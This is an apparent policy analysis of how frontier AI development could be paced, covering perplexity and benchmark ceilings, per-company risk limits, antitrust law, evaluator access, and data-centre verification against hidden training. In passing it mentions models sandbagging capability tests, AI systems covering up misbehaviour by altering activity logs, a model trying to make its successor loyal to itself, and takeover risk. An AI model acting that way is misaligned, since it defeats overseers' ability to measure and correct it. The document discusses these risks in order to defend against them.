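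Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.386 and −0.223. Their average is −0.768, so the perplexity is exp(0.768), or about 2.15. This is about the same uncertainty as choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

OpenAI publishes the log-perplexity, which is the average before taking the exponential (0.768 in the example). The table gives the levels in Pachocki's post and the corresponding perplexities.

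| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model given open maths problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to long-standing problems |
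| Next window | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

These differences are more significant than they look because they are averages over a great many tokens. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at a loss of 0.76, and would be about 50% in the next window.

### How OpenAI's scores changed

Progress was very uneven. On OpenAI's chart, thezvi finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The unusually large GPT-4.5 scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did 14 months later. Scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had improved a great deal by GPT-6.2, which OpenAI launched on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). The next internal model scores even higher.

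Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in October 2025, citing Epoch AI's estimates, that GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than its predecessor, whereas each earlier GPT generation had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last. The flat stretch plausibly occurred because researchers had found ways to improve performance with less compute, and because another hundredfold step would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI thought a run of that size would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

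Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. The chart is therefore good evidence that pretraining sped up, but weak evidence that a feedback loop caused it.

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when an upgrade to a model at about 0.76 suddenly produced one solution after another. He worries that something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and thinks that work on alignment and monitoring probably wouldn't keep up. If GPT-5.2 scored about 0.9 in December 2025 and OpenAI had a model at 0.76 within 11 months, the same pace would bring it to 0.68–0.70 in another five or six months. A straight line through two approximate points is a poor forecast, but it suggests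 that companies have little time to agree on a limit in that range.

Nobody knows whether that window is the right place for a limit. Pachocki says it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said that nobody on Earth had predicted it. thezvi adds that perplexity and mathematical ability may have improved together only because everything was improving. Anyone who set a limit would be guessing how dangerous the models just below it are.

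Even so, a perplexity limit has a clear advantage over a cap on FLOP. A company can use better methods to build a stronger model within a compute cap, but a perplexity limit applies however the model reached its score. For this reason, Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute, though he isn't sure it is exactly the right metric. A developer can also track perplexity during pretraining and stop a run before the model crosses the limit.

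### Gains that perplexity misses

Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity. In a table from Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1 model, from December 2024, scored 142.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 a year later. At 4.5 points per doubling of effective compute, that gain of about nine points is equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, and it came while perplexity was flat. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity, OpenAI could still have released almost everything up to GPT-5.2.

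A company that reached the ceiling could therefore stop pretraining and use its chips for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's "other evaluations" would have to catch any capabilities this produced, so they would be a large part of the rule rather than a supplement to it.

### Whether companies could compare their scores

Perplexity also depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, warns that changing the size of the vocabulary is enough to reduce it. Suppose model A has a log-perplexity of 0.80 with tokens that average 4 bytes of text, and model B has 0.84 with tokens that average 4.4 bytes. Model A looks better, but each of its tokens covers less text. A fairer measure is

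bits per byte = log-perplexity ÷ (ln 2 × bytes per token).

This comes to 0.289 for A and 0.275 for B, so B is in fact the better predictor.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the published series doesn't correct for that, the flat stretch may hide some real progress. Toby Ord suspects the shape of the chart could be a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts it but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI admits it held out only a small amount of text.

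The choice of text matters too. OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its internal code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki notes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they trained on. For the same reason, a current model whose developer favoured ordinary prose might look weaker than it is. Diario TI notes that outsiders can't check the figures because the code is private. Publishing the code would let anyone repeat the test, but it would also let anyone train on the code and get a misleadingly low score.

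One other company, Microsoft, has used the test. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, reported that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and had OpenAI's permission to use the text. Suleyman calls this a special case and expects that other companies may need to measure in bits per byte and use different test texts. The obvious next step seems to be for an independent body to keep a collection of new, private text and test every model on it.

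Even with a common test, a model can have a lower perplexity and still be wrong more often, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) explains. In an extreme case, one model always gives the correct token a probability of 0.45 and a wrong token 0.55. It ranks the wrong token first every time, yet its log-perplexity is 0.80. Another model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 in 70% of cases and 0.02 in the rest. It is right 70% of the time but has a worse log-perplexity, 1.25, because perplexity heavily penalises confident mistakes. Real frontier models differ much less than this, so the example casts more doubt on comparisons between models with similar perplexity than on the whole series.

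The other problem is that nobody knows how low log-perplexity can go. Some text is impossible to predict, so the floor is above zero. If it is 0.60, the step from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the remaining avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same step removes only about a sixth. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger leaps in intelligence, so equal steps between successive limits could become steadily more dangerous.

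### Benchmark indices and deliberate underperformance

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would count gains from reinforcement learning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes its method, which puts models and benchmarks on one scale so that researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. This matters for a long-lasting ceiling because most benchmarks soon become too easy. The AI Futures Project suggests using an index like this, with more weight on risky abilities such as automated AI research.

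But the scores are imprecise. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 a score of 152, with a range of about 149 to 157. The frontier has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so that range covers around seven months of progress. A regulator with a ceiling of 154 couldn't tell whether GPT-5.2 was above or below it. Testers also need a model that can already attempt the tasks, so they would often discover that a model was over the limit only after most of its training was done.

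Benchmarks may also overstate what models can do in practice. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's models could finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. A ceiling on a benchmark index might therefore stop a company too early.

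Internal records of agents' research work would be a more direct measure of the danger that pacing is meant to address. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. OpenAI thinks that companies should have to report such indicators publicly. A threshold on them would be relevant, but whether a company crossed it would depend on how the company chose and graded its own tasks.

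Any ceiling also gives companies a reason to make their models look less capable than they are. The AI Futures Project warns that a company might train its model to underperform on tests of AI research. It suggests that evaluators fine-tune the model on research tasks, since a model trained to underperform should recover the ability with little training. Automated auditors could also search the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to fail. Private benchmarks would make the index harder to game.

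Perplexity has the same weakness. Companies now try to make it as low as possible, but under a ceiling the leading company would want a higher perplexity on the official test text. It could leave similar text out of its training data with little effect on the model's other abilities. A common test would therefore need varied text, and probably some that the company didn't expect.

### A limit on risk itself

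The AI Futures Project regards both compute and capability as imperfect proxies for risk. Its preferred rule, if the government can prepare properly, is a maximum level of risk for each company, such as a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of human control).

Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk for a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company. The estimates have to be made in advance because a first failure could be irreversible, leaving no chance to learn from it. A company would present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that its operations are safe enough.

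The 1% comes from an example with very uncertain numbers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates all coding to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way is 75%. The AI Futures Project guesses that a risk limit could reduce this to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 17 months, there are 3 × 17 = 51 chances for something to go wrong, and the total risk is

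1 − 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 0.40.

This treats each month at each company as an independent risk. On the same assumption, the 75% risk at full speed is about 2.5% per company per month, so the rule would cut the monthly risk by 60%. The AI Futures Project would allow more than 1% in the worst months, because the early months are probably safer than average.

The AI Futures Project calls the limit of 1% risk per month enormously high. The US aviation regulator allows a catastrophic failure condition at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk is roughly 14,000 times that hourly rate, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash. The AI Futures Project still thinks that even 1% could be extremely hard to achieve when AI is changing very fast.

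A monthly limit on each company's risk does not cap the total. If more cautious development took 30 months instead of 17 and each company still used its full 1% every month, the total risk would rise to about 60%. With six companies instead of three, it would reach 64% in the original 17 months. A government that wanted to limit the total would have to lower the monthly limit as development slowed or as more companies reached the frontier. It might do better to set a total for the whole transition and divide it up.

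### What safety assessments could do better

The case for assessing risk is that it would encourage companies to choose safer methods. Under the 70% rule, a company's compute share stays the same even if it switches to one. Under a risk limit, switching could earn it permission to move faster. It would then have a reason to adopt algorithms that need ten times as much compute but are easier to control, and to agree with its rivals to all use them. It would also have a reason to spend more on monitoring and to avoid training methods that teach models to hide their reasoning.

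Suppose a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model rather than to people. A limit on the share of compute given to unreleased models would slow the company's research but leave the model in place. Assessors could raise their risk estimate until the company withdrew the model and fixed the problem. To keep the estimate low before any such incident, the company would need to show who has the authority to withdraw a model and what staff would do if a training run produced a more capable model than they expected.

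A risk limit would also put more of the slowdown late in the process, where the AI Futures Project wants it, without anyone having to adjust percentages. But this would happen only if the assessors noticed the danger rising.

### Whether anyone can estimate 1%

That condition is the main weakness. Suppose the assessors report 1% a month when the true risk is 3%. Over 51 company-months, the total risk comes to about 79%, slightly worse than the 75% at full speed in the example, and everyone would believe the limit was working. People wouldn't discover the mistake from experience in time, because with three companies at 3% a month, a year would still pass without a catastrophe about a third of the time.

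Averaging doesn't remove the problem, because whoever picks the assessors and their weights has a great deal of influence over the result. If three assessors with equal weights estimate 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%, the average is 1.2% and the company has to stop. If the government drops the third assessor, the average falls to 0.35%, which is well under the limit, and the company can go ahead.

The AI Futures Project shares many of these doubts. It says the scheme needs competent assessors, and that METR's existing risk report contains no numerical estimates of the kind the rule requires. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and a badly run scheme could displace rules that are harder to manipulate. A hostile government could also use biased estimates to punish a company. Because the limit covers near-term risk, companies would have less reason to pay for safety research that takes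 years.

These objections are strong enough that a risk limit seems a poor choice for a first rule. Assessors could still publish risk estimates for a few years before anyone enforces a limit based on them, while the government relies on simpler limits. Any large disagreements between assessors would be useful to know about.

### Who would set the ceiling

Amodei wants Congress to set the rules and an agency to have the power to block models. OpenAI's November proposal relies on standards that companies agree among themselves, and Diario TI notes that the proposal gives governments no specific role. The AI Futures Project also considers a voluntary version of its risk limit, in which companies that trust the same assessors reduce their risk step by step as they see others do the same. It considers this version very fragile because one defection could send everyone back to racing.

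In the United States, such agreements have an antitrust problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat some kinds, including price fixing and agreements to restrict output, as illegal per se, without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

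A promise among competitors never to train a model to a log-perplexity below 0.70 would look a lot like an output restriction, because they would be agreeing not to build better products. Holland & Knight doubts that even a very strong safety argument could save an agreement once a court has decided that its only purpose is to limit output. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from a society of engineers that had barred its members from competitive bidding.

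A court would view an agreement very differently depending on how companies frame it. Holland & Knight contrasts a pact to slow development collectively with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. OpenAI's idea falls somewhere between the two. A company could pass the threshold once it met the monitoring standard, so the agreement needn't restrict output permanently. But if nobody knew how to meet the standard, the agreement would in practice be a joint halt. Publishing perplexity scores alone carries less risk, as long as each company decides to do so independently.

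The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research, but Holland & Knight considers the protection only partial and recommends involving the government, possibly with a new exemption from Congress. In September, Amodei similarly suggested government mediation or antitrust waivers.

The White House accord is the closest thing to government involvement so far. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Altman says that in the accord the companies also agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety, and he thinks a discussion of perplexity could help with those goals.

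The accord may be a natural place for companies to agree on a common test, but it probably wouldn't protect a common ceiling from an antitrust suit. In its 1940 ruling on price fixing by oil companies, the Supreme Court said that officials' tacit approval would not have given the companies immunity. A president's support might make federal prosecutors less likely to sue, but states and private plaintiffs still could. A ceiling set by legislation would avoid most of this problem, because each company would be obeying the law rather than a deal with its rivals.

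A ceiling also affects the leading company most, because it has to stop first while the others can keep improving until they reach the ceiling too. The leader gives up its lead, so it has the most reason to dispute the measure. OpenAI was the first to publish its own scores. Amodei has welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability, but Anthropic had not released comparable figures by the end of November. thezvi thinks securities law may have discouraged Anthropic from releasing them before 14 December, when the quiet period after its share sale ends.

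## How compliance could be checked

A company that stops at a ceiling while its rivals catch up will want to know that they stop there too. To confirm this, an outsider has to observe whatever the rule limits. The table lists the limits from easiest to hardest to check inside one country, assuming the outsider can see each company's records.

| Limit | What an outsider has to observe | Main difficulty |
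| --- | --- | --- |
| Full pause | Whether any training is going on | Small experiments are easy to miss |
| Cap on a training run | The operations in each run | Finding all the runs that went into one model |
| Minimum share for customers | What every chip is doing | Deciding which category each job belongs to |
| Ceiling on a test score | The score of every model, including unreleased ones | The company may want its models to score badly |
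| Waiting period | Which model did which research | Deciding what counts as research |
| Ceiling on risk | The chance of a catastrophe | No measurement can confirm the estimate |

This order is a judgement, and the details of a rule could change it. A cap is fairly easy to check because a frontier run uses thousands of chips for weeks. A share rule needs the same kind of records, but for the whole company. A test score is quick to obtain, but testers need access to every model and a test that works equally well for all developers. Perplexity is not yet such a test.

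A waiting period would be much easier to check if nobody could use the new model at all, since access logs would show any use. If testing and safety work were exempt, auditors would also have to judge what each use was for.

### Auditing the use of compute

An auditor can start by estimating how many operations a company's chips could have performed, then subtract those its records explain. For example, 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed perform about 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. If the logs show 7 × 10²⁵ for customers and 2 × 10²⁵ for declared training runs, then 10²⁵ operations are unaccounted for, enough to train a model at the European Union's threshold.

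But the 40% is an estimate. If the chips ran at 36%, they performed only 9 × 10²⁵ operations and nothing is missing. Auditors therefore need records of individual jobs, which show who started each one, on which chips, and for how long. They also have to inspect some of the jobs to check that their descriptions are true. Purchase records, cloud contracts and electricity bills provide a further check, because the company's suppliers have copies.

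The logs also have to be reliable. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour and urged developers to treat the tools that record AI activity as critical to security. If AI agents run most of a company's jobs, an auditor needs to know whether those agents can alter the records.

A company's employees can fill some of the gaps. The AI Futures Project thinks that staff interviews, whistleblower protections and harsh penalties might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, though it would prefer auditors inside the company as well. Many engineers know about a large training run, and any of them could report it. This safeguard will probably weaken as AI takes over more of the work, because fewer people will know what is running.

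Fist and colleagues ask Congress to pass a law protecting whistleblowers. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in both parties might support this, but is less sure of it than of support for stronger chip export controls. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

### What the companies promised

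Embedded evaluators would do much of this auditing under Amodei's September plan. They could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices, according to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei also thought voluntary standards among companies would work better if permanent evaluators could verify compliance.

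He wanted the evaluators to be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication in their negotiations, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Three days later, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic told Reuters that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it only redacts confidential information and doesn't seek to approve the full text.

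The companies were worried about trade secrets, so they discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. They have some reason to worry, since METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers didn't reach any sensitive information.

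### What access evaluators have had since

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

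Anthropic has given six METR researchers employee-level access and encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues in alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This is a large step beyond METR's earlier reviews, which relied more on what Anthropic chose to send. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what the company sent for the review of its February risk report: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

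METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started in that tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table gives the terms that the companies and assessors have disclosed.

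| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | One run at first; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results on internal models |
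| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors do get useful material. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and copies of models saved during training. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons.

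This falls short of the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. None of the four projects includes checking whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* calls the primary job of an evaluator. If OpenAI promised a waiting period, these assessors would have no mandate to check whether it kept that promise. METR's access at Anthropic should be enough to check the company's 14-day wait, if the two agreed to make that part of METR's work.

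Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the November terms as a retreat. The company ostensibly fired them for improperly sharing information with outside safety researchers. Justified or not, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking openly to assessors, thezvi thinks.

### How independent the evaluators are

An evaluator who needs the company's permission to return has a reason to be tactful. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, stood by their findings but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report, according to The Indian Express.

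That investigation also shows how slowly outside researchers can get evidence. OpenAI first allowed them two days on site, which became six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. There was far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Auditors who had to classify every job in a company's data centres would face the same problem year-round.

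Evaluators' financial ties to developers also matter. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. An open letter from evaluators argues against other significant business ties of this kind.

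The supervisors inside large banks, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, work for a regulator that can demand records and punish a bank. If an AI company refuses a request from METR or Apollo, they can only report the refusal. To make evaluators properly independent, the law that Amodei outlined in November would also need to specify who chooses them, who pays them, and what happens when a company withholds something.

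### Checking machines when states distrust each other

Auditors and whistleblowers work best where the government wants to enforce the rule. Within one country, preparation makes pacing less burdensome and more effective, but the AI Futures Project doesn't consider preparation essential. An agreement between rival states is harder to police because a government might be breaking it. A whistleblower would then be accusing the state, and neither side is likely to give the other's inspectors the same access to its best laboratories that employees have.

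Researchers have therefore looked for ways to tell from outside whether machines are serving customers or training models. Most of the methods rely on how much data the machines exchange. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly send each other huge updates to the model. Machines that serve a language model mainly exchange text, which is far less data.

A full set of checks on a data centre would work roughly as follows:

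1. The operator declares which model each rack of chips is running.
2. Inspectors disconnect the fastest cables between racks, or attach devices to the cables that record traffic and limit its speed.
3. They take a random sample of the recorded requests, run the declared model on them again, and compare the answers.
4. They calculate how much computing or memory all the recorded requests needed, and compare this with what the machines can do.
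5. From time to time they have the machines erase their memory and reload the declared model from an approved copy.

The inspectors need a copy of the model for the third step, and the recorded traffic includes customers' messages. The copy and the recorded traffic would have to stay on equipment that both sides trust.

### How much a speed limit on cables does

Text needs little bandwidth. In late 2025, Google had computing power equal to about 3 million H100s and processed about 480 trillion tokens a month. For a rack of 100 chips, this comes to roughly 6,000 tokens, or about 25 kilobytes of text, a second. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second per rack would therefore leave room for ordinary service.

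Suppose a training run has to send a 10-gigabyte update between racks 1,000 times, and each update has to wait for the one before.

| Speed between racks | One update | 1,000 updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 gigabytes a second (fast cables) | 0.025 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 100 megabytes a second (internet speeds) | 100 seconds | 28 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second (text only) | 28 hours | 3.2 years |

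Real runs need more updates than this, but developers can make the updates smaller and send them less often. Researchers already work on this because fast cables are expensive. RL also needs less communication than pretraining, because much of its compute goes to the model's attempts at tasks. The table is therefore a better guide to pretraining with today's methods than to training in general.

### Recomputing answers and erasing memory

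Recomputation shows whether the answers leaving a data centre really came from the declared model. If a fraction f of the answers came from something else, the chance that a random sample of n answers misses all of them is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the answers would fail to match when recomputed, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. If 0.01% would fail, inspectors need to sample about 30,000 answers for the same confidence, which is still a small number for a large data centre. Recomputing 1% of the answers takes only about 1% more inference.

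Even when a developer reports a model's output honestly, inspectors who rerun the model may get a different result, because small differences between chips can change the output. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate some mismatches. In current prototypes, about 1% of output can differ without being flagged. More exact methods of running and rerunning models would reduce that tolerance, but checking a larger sample would not.

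Erasing memory is meant to stop a machine from gradually building up something undeclared. Inspectors give the chips a starting number from which to generate random-looking data that fills the memory, then ask randomly chosen chips for pieces of it. A chip that had kept something else would have to regenerate the missing data, and inspectors could detect the delay. The erasure has to be extremely thorough, because a small model of 1 gigabyte would take up only about 0.005% of the memory in a rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each.

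### Whether these checks would work in time

A short study in 2026, on which the author spent about a week, asked whether governments could install such checks quickly and how much they would slow training. It found that existing prototypes would hardly slow it at all. To be confident of a substantial slowdown, the author wanted at least one of three much stricter measures:

- Inspectors can account for more than 95% of the machines' computing or memory.
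- The machines erase their memory every few minutes.
- No more than 0.01% of output can escape recomputation, a hundredth of the present figure.

Any one of these restrictions would probably make training with current algorithms impractical. The author guessed that developers would then need at least a year to find algorithms that worked, if they could find any. The guess assumes that AI isn't rapidly speeding up research. In the kind of acceleration that pacing is meant to control, the search could take much less time.

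The measures also differ in how soon they could be ready. Given a year's notice, inspectors could securely remove fast cables and install bandwidth limits, which are the simplest steps and need no new chips. Recomputation and accounting for computing or memory would probably be practical too, but erasing memory thoroughly enough might not be. The author knew of no working prototype that met any of the three standards, but later became more optimistic and expected demonstrations of some of them within a few months. These estimates come from one person's week of work, which is weak support for a treaty, and they need testing on real data centres by people trying to defeat the checks.

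Even strict checks would leave a lot of research unaffected, because they target training that spans many racks, and a single rack can run many small experiments. An agreement that relied on these checks could therefore limit the size of new models much more reliably than it could limit the search for better methods.

### Computing capacity that nobody declares

These checks apply only to machines that inspectors know about. Inside one country, a company would find it difficult to hide a large data centre from its suppliers, its bank and the tax authorities, but a state could hide one more easily. According to the 2026 study, intelligence agencies have typically misjudged hidden military assets, such as tanks and warheads, by about 15%. The study predicts that chips would be easier to count, but that it would still be hard to rule out that a country had hidden 5% of its computing capacity.

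The study's first standard is 95% because there is little point in accounting for declared machines much more precisely than inspectors can count undeclared ones.

How much it matters if a country hides 5% of its chips depends on the compute limit. If a country with the equivalent of a million H100s hides 50,000 of them, the hidden chips can perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations a month. That is 50 times the cap in the MIRI draft agreement, so enforcing that cap would require far better detection. The same chips would take 20 months to complete a frontier run of 10²⁷ operations, so pacing near today's frontier can tolerate more hidden capacity than a halt far below it, at least at first. That tolerance would shrink if algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, because a model of the same quality would need only about a sixth as much compute by the end of those 20 months.

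Early preparation matters partly because inspectors can count chips most easily before anyone has a strong reason to hide them. The verification equipment also takes time to build and test. If governments start only after they sign an agreement, they may wait a year for the stricter checks while companies keep training. Fist and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on verification technology now, so that countries that don't trust each other have a basis for an agreement.

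In the longer run, manufacturers could build security features into the chips. The 2026 study suggests that these could be more robust than anything added to existing data centres, and that governments might have them ready after about two years of work. If manufacturers put the features only into new chips, and the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, chips without them would provide about 9% of that capacity two years after production began and about 3% after three.

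## What would happen if only the United States slowed down

An agreement with China that inspectors could check may take years, so the first pacing law would probably bind only American companies. The usual objection is that Chinese developers would carry on at the same speed and soon take the lead. But a December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, concludes that the United States could slow down and stay ahead more easily than many people think, because Chinese developers owe much of their progress to following American ones.

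### How far behind China is

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American developers, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work.

The first figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier on its capabilities index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI uses release dates, which probably understate the gap because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would add about two months for this, but the headline figure doesn't include them.

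For the second figure, ChinaTalk starts from an estimate that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting compute the Chinese developers rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, that advantage should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, seems to shorten that lead by about 6.5 months. The 6.5-month estimate draws on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's published experiments.

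A sixteenfold increase is four doublings, so each doubling of compute is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. Distillation therefore helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips (two doublings). 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* makes this comparison.

The 13-month figure depends heavily on how one counts the chips. In August, the Institute for Progress put the American advantage at about tenfold, which gives 11 months at 3.25 months per doubling. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis in which the United States had 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China had 14%. That ratio gives only about 8 months, and would leave very little for distillation to explain. But it compares whole countries, so a ratio for the leading developers is probably a better guide.

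Another possibility is that Chinese developers get more out of each chip. ChinaTalk doubts this, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and are therefore more likely to find better methods.

### How followers gain

ChinaTalk calls this process "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Distillation is the best-documented part. A developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, so its model gains skills that the other company needed expensive RL to produce. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which training a small DeepSeek model on 800,000 examples written by DeepSeek's strongest model raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected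 more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has reduced the harvested data by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around it. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through overseas proxies. Hiding the reasoning helps less in programming, because customers still see the model's code and actions and can test whether the code works. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

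Followers gain in several other ways:

- They buy practice environments and specialised datasets months later, when these cost far less.
- They learn methods from publications, gossip and people who change jobs. Knowing that something works also tells them where to put their effort. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.
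- They may steal models outright. The Institute for Progress believes that well-resourced state-backed groups can currently steal the weights of American models.
- They use American chips, which they buy, smuggle or rent. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

The last of these has become harder. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has covered certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that some operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Zhipu's next flagship model was already late by then. A person familiar with Moonshot, another Chinese developer, said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year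 if it lost all overseas compute.

The average effect may be smaller. China gets nearly a quarter of its compute by renting it abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. At 3.25 months per doubling of compute, losing the rented compute would set China back by about 1.3 months, and losing both sources by about 2.8 months. These losses would allow a longer American slowdown, though large chip stockpiles at companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance could soften the losses.

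### Why China would slow down too

If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese developers would gradually run out of better models to copy and proven methods to repeat. On ChinaTalk's figures, they would need about 6.5 to 13.5 months to catch up. The lower figure assumes that they keep their present speed without help, and the higher figure assumes that they get no further benefit from following American companies. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is 4 to 8 months and that China would take about a year to catch up after an American halt, which is towards the upper end of ChinaTalk's range.

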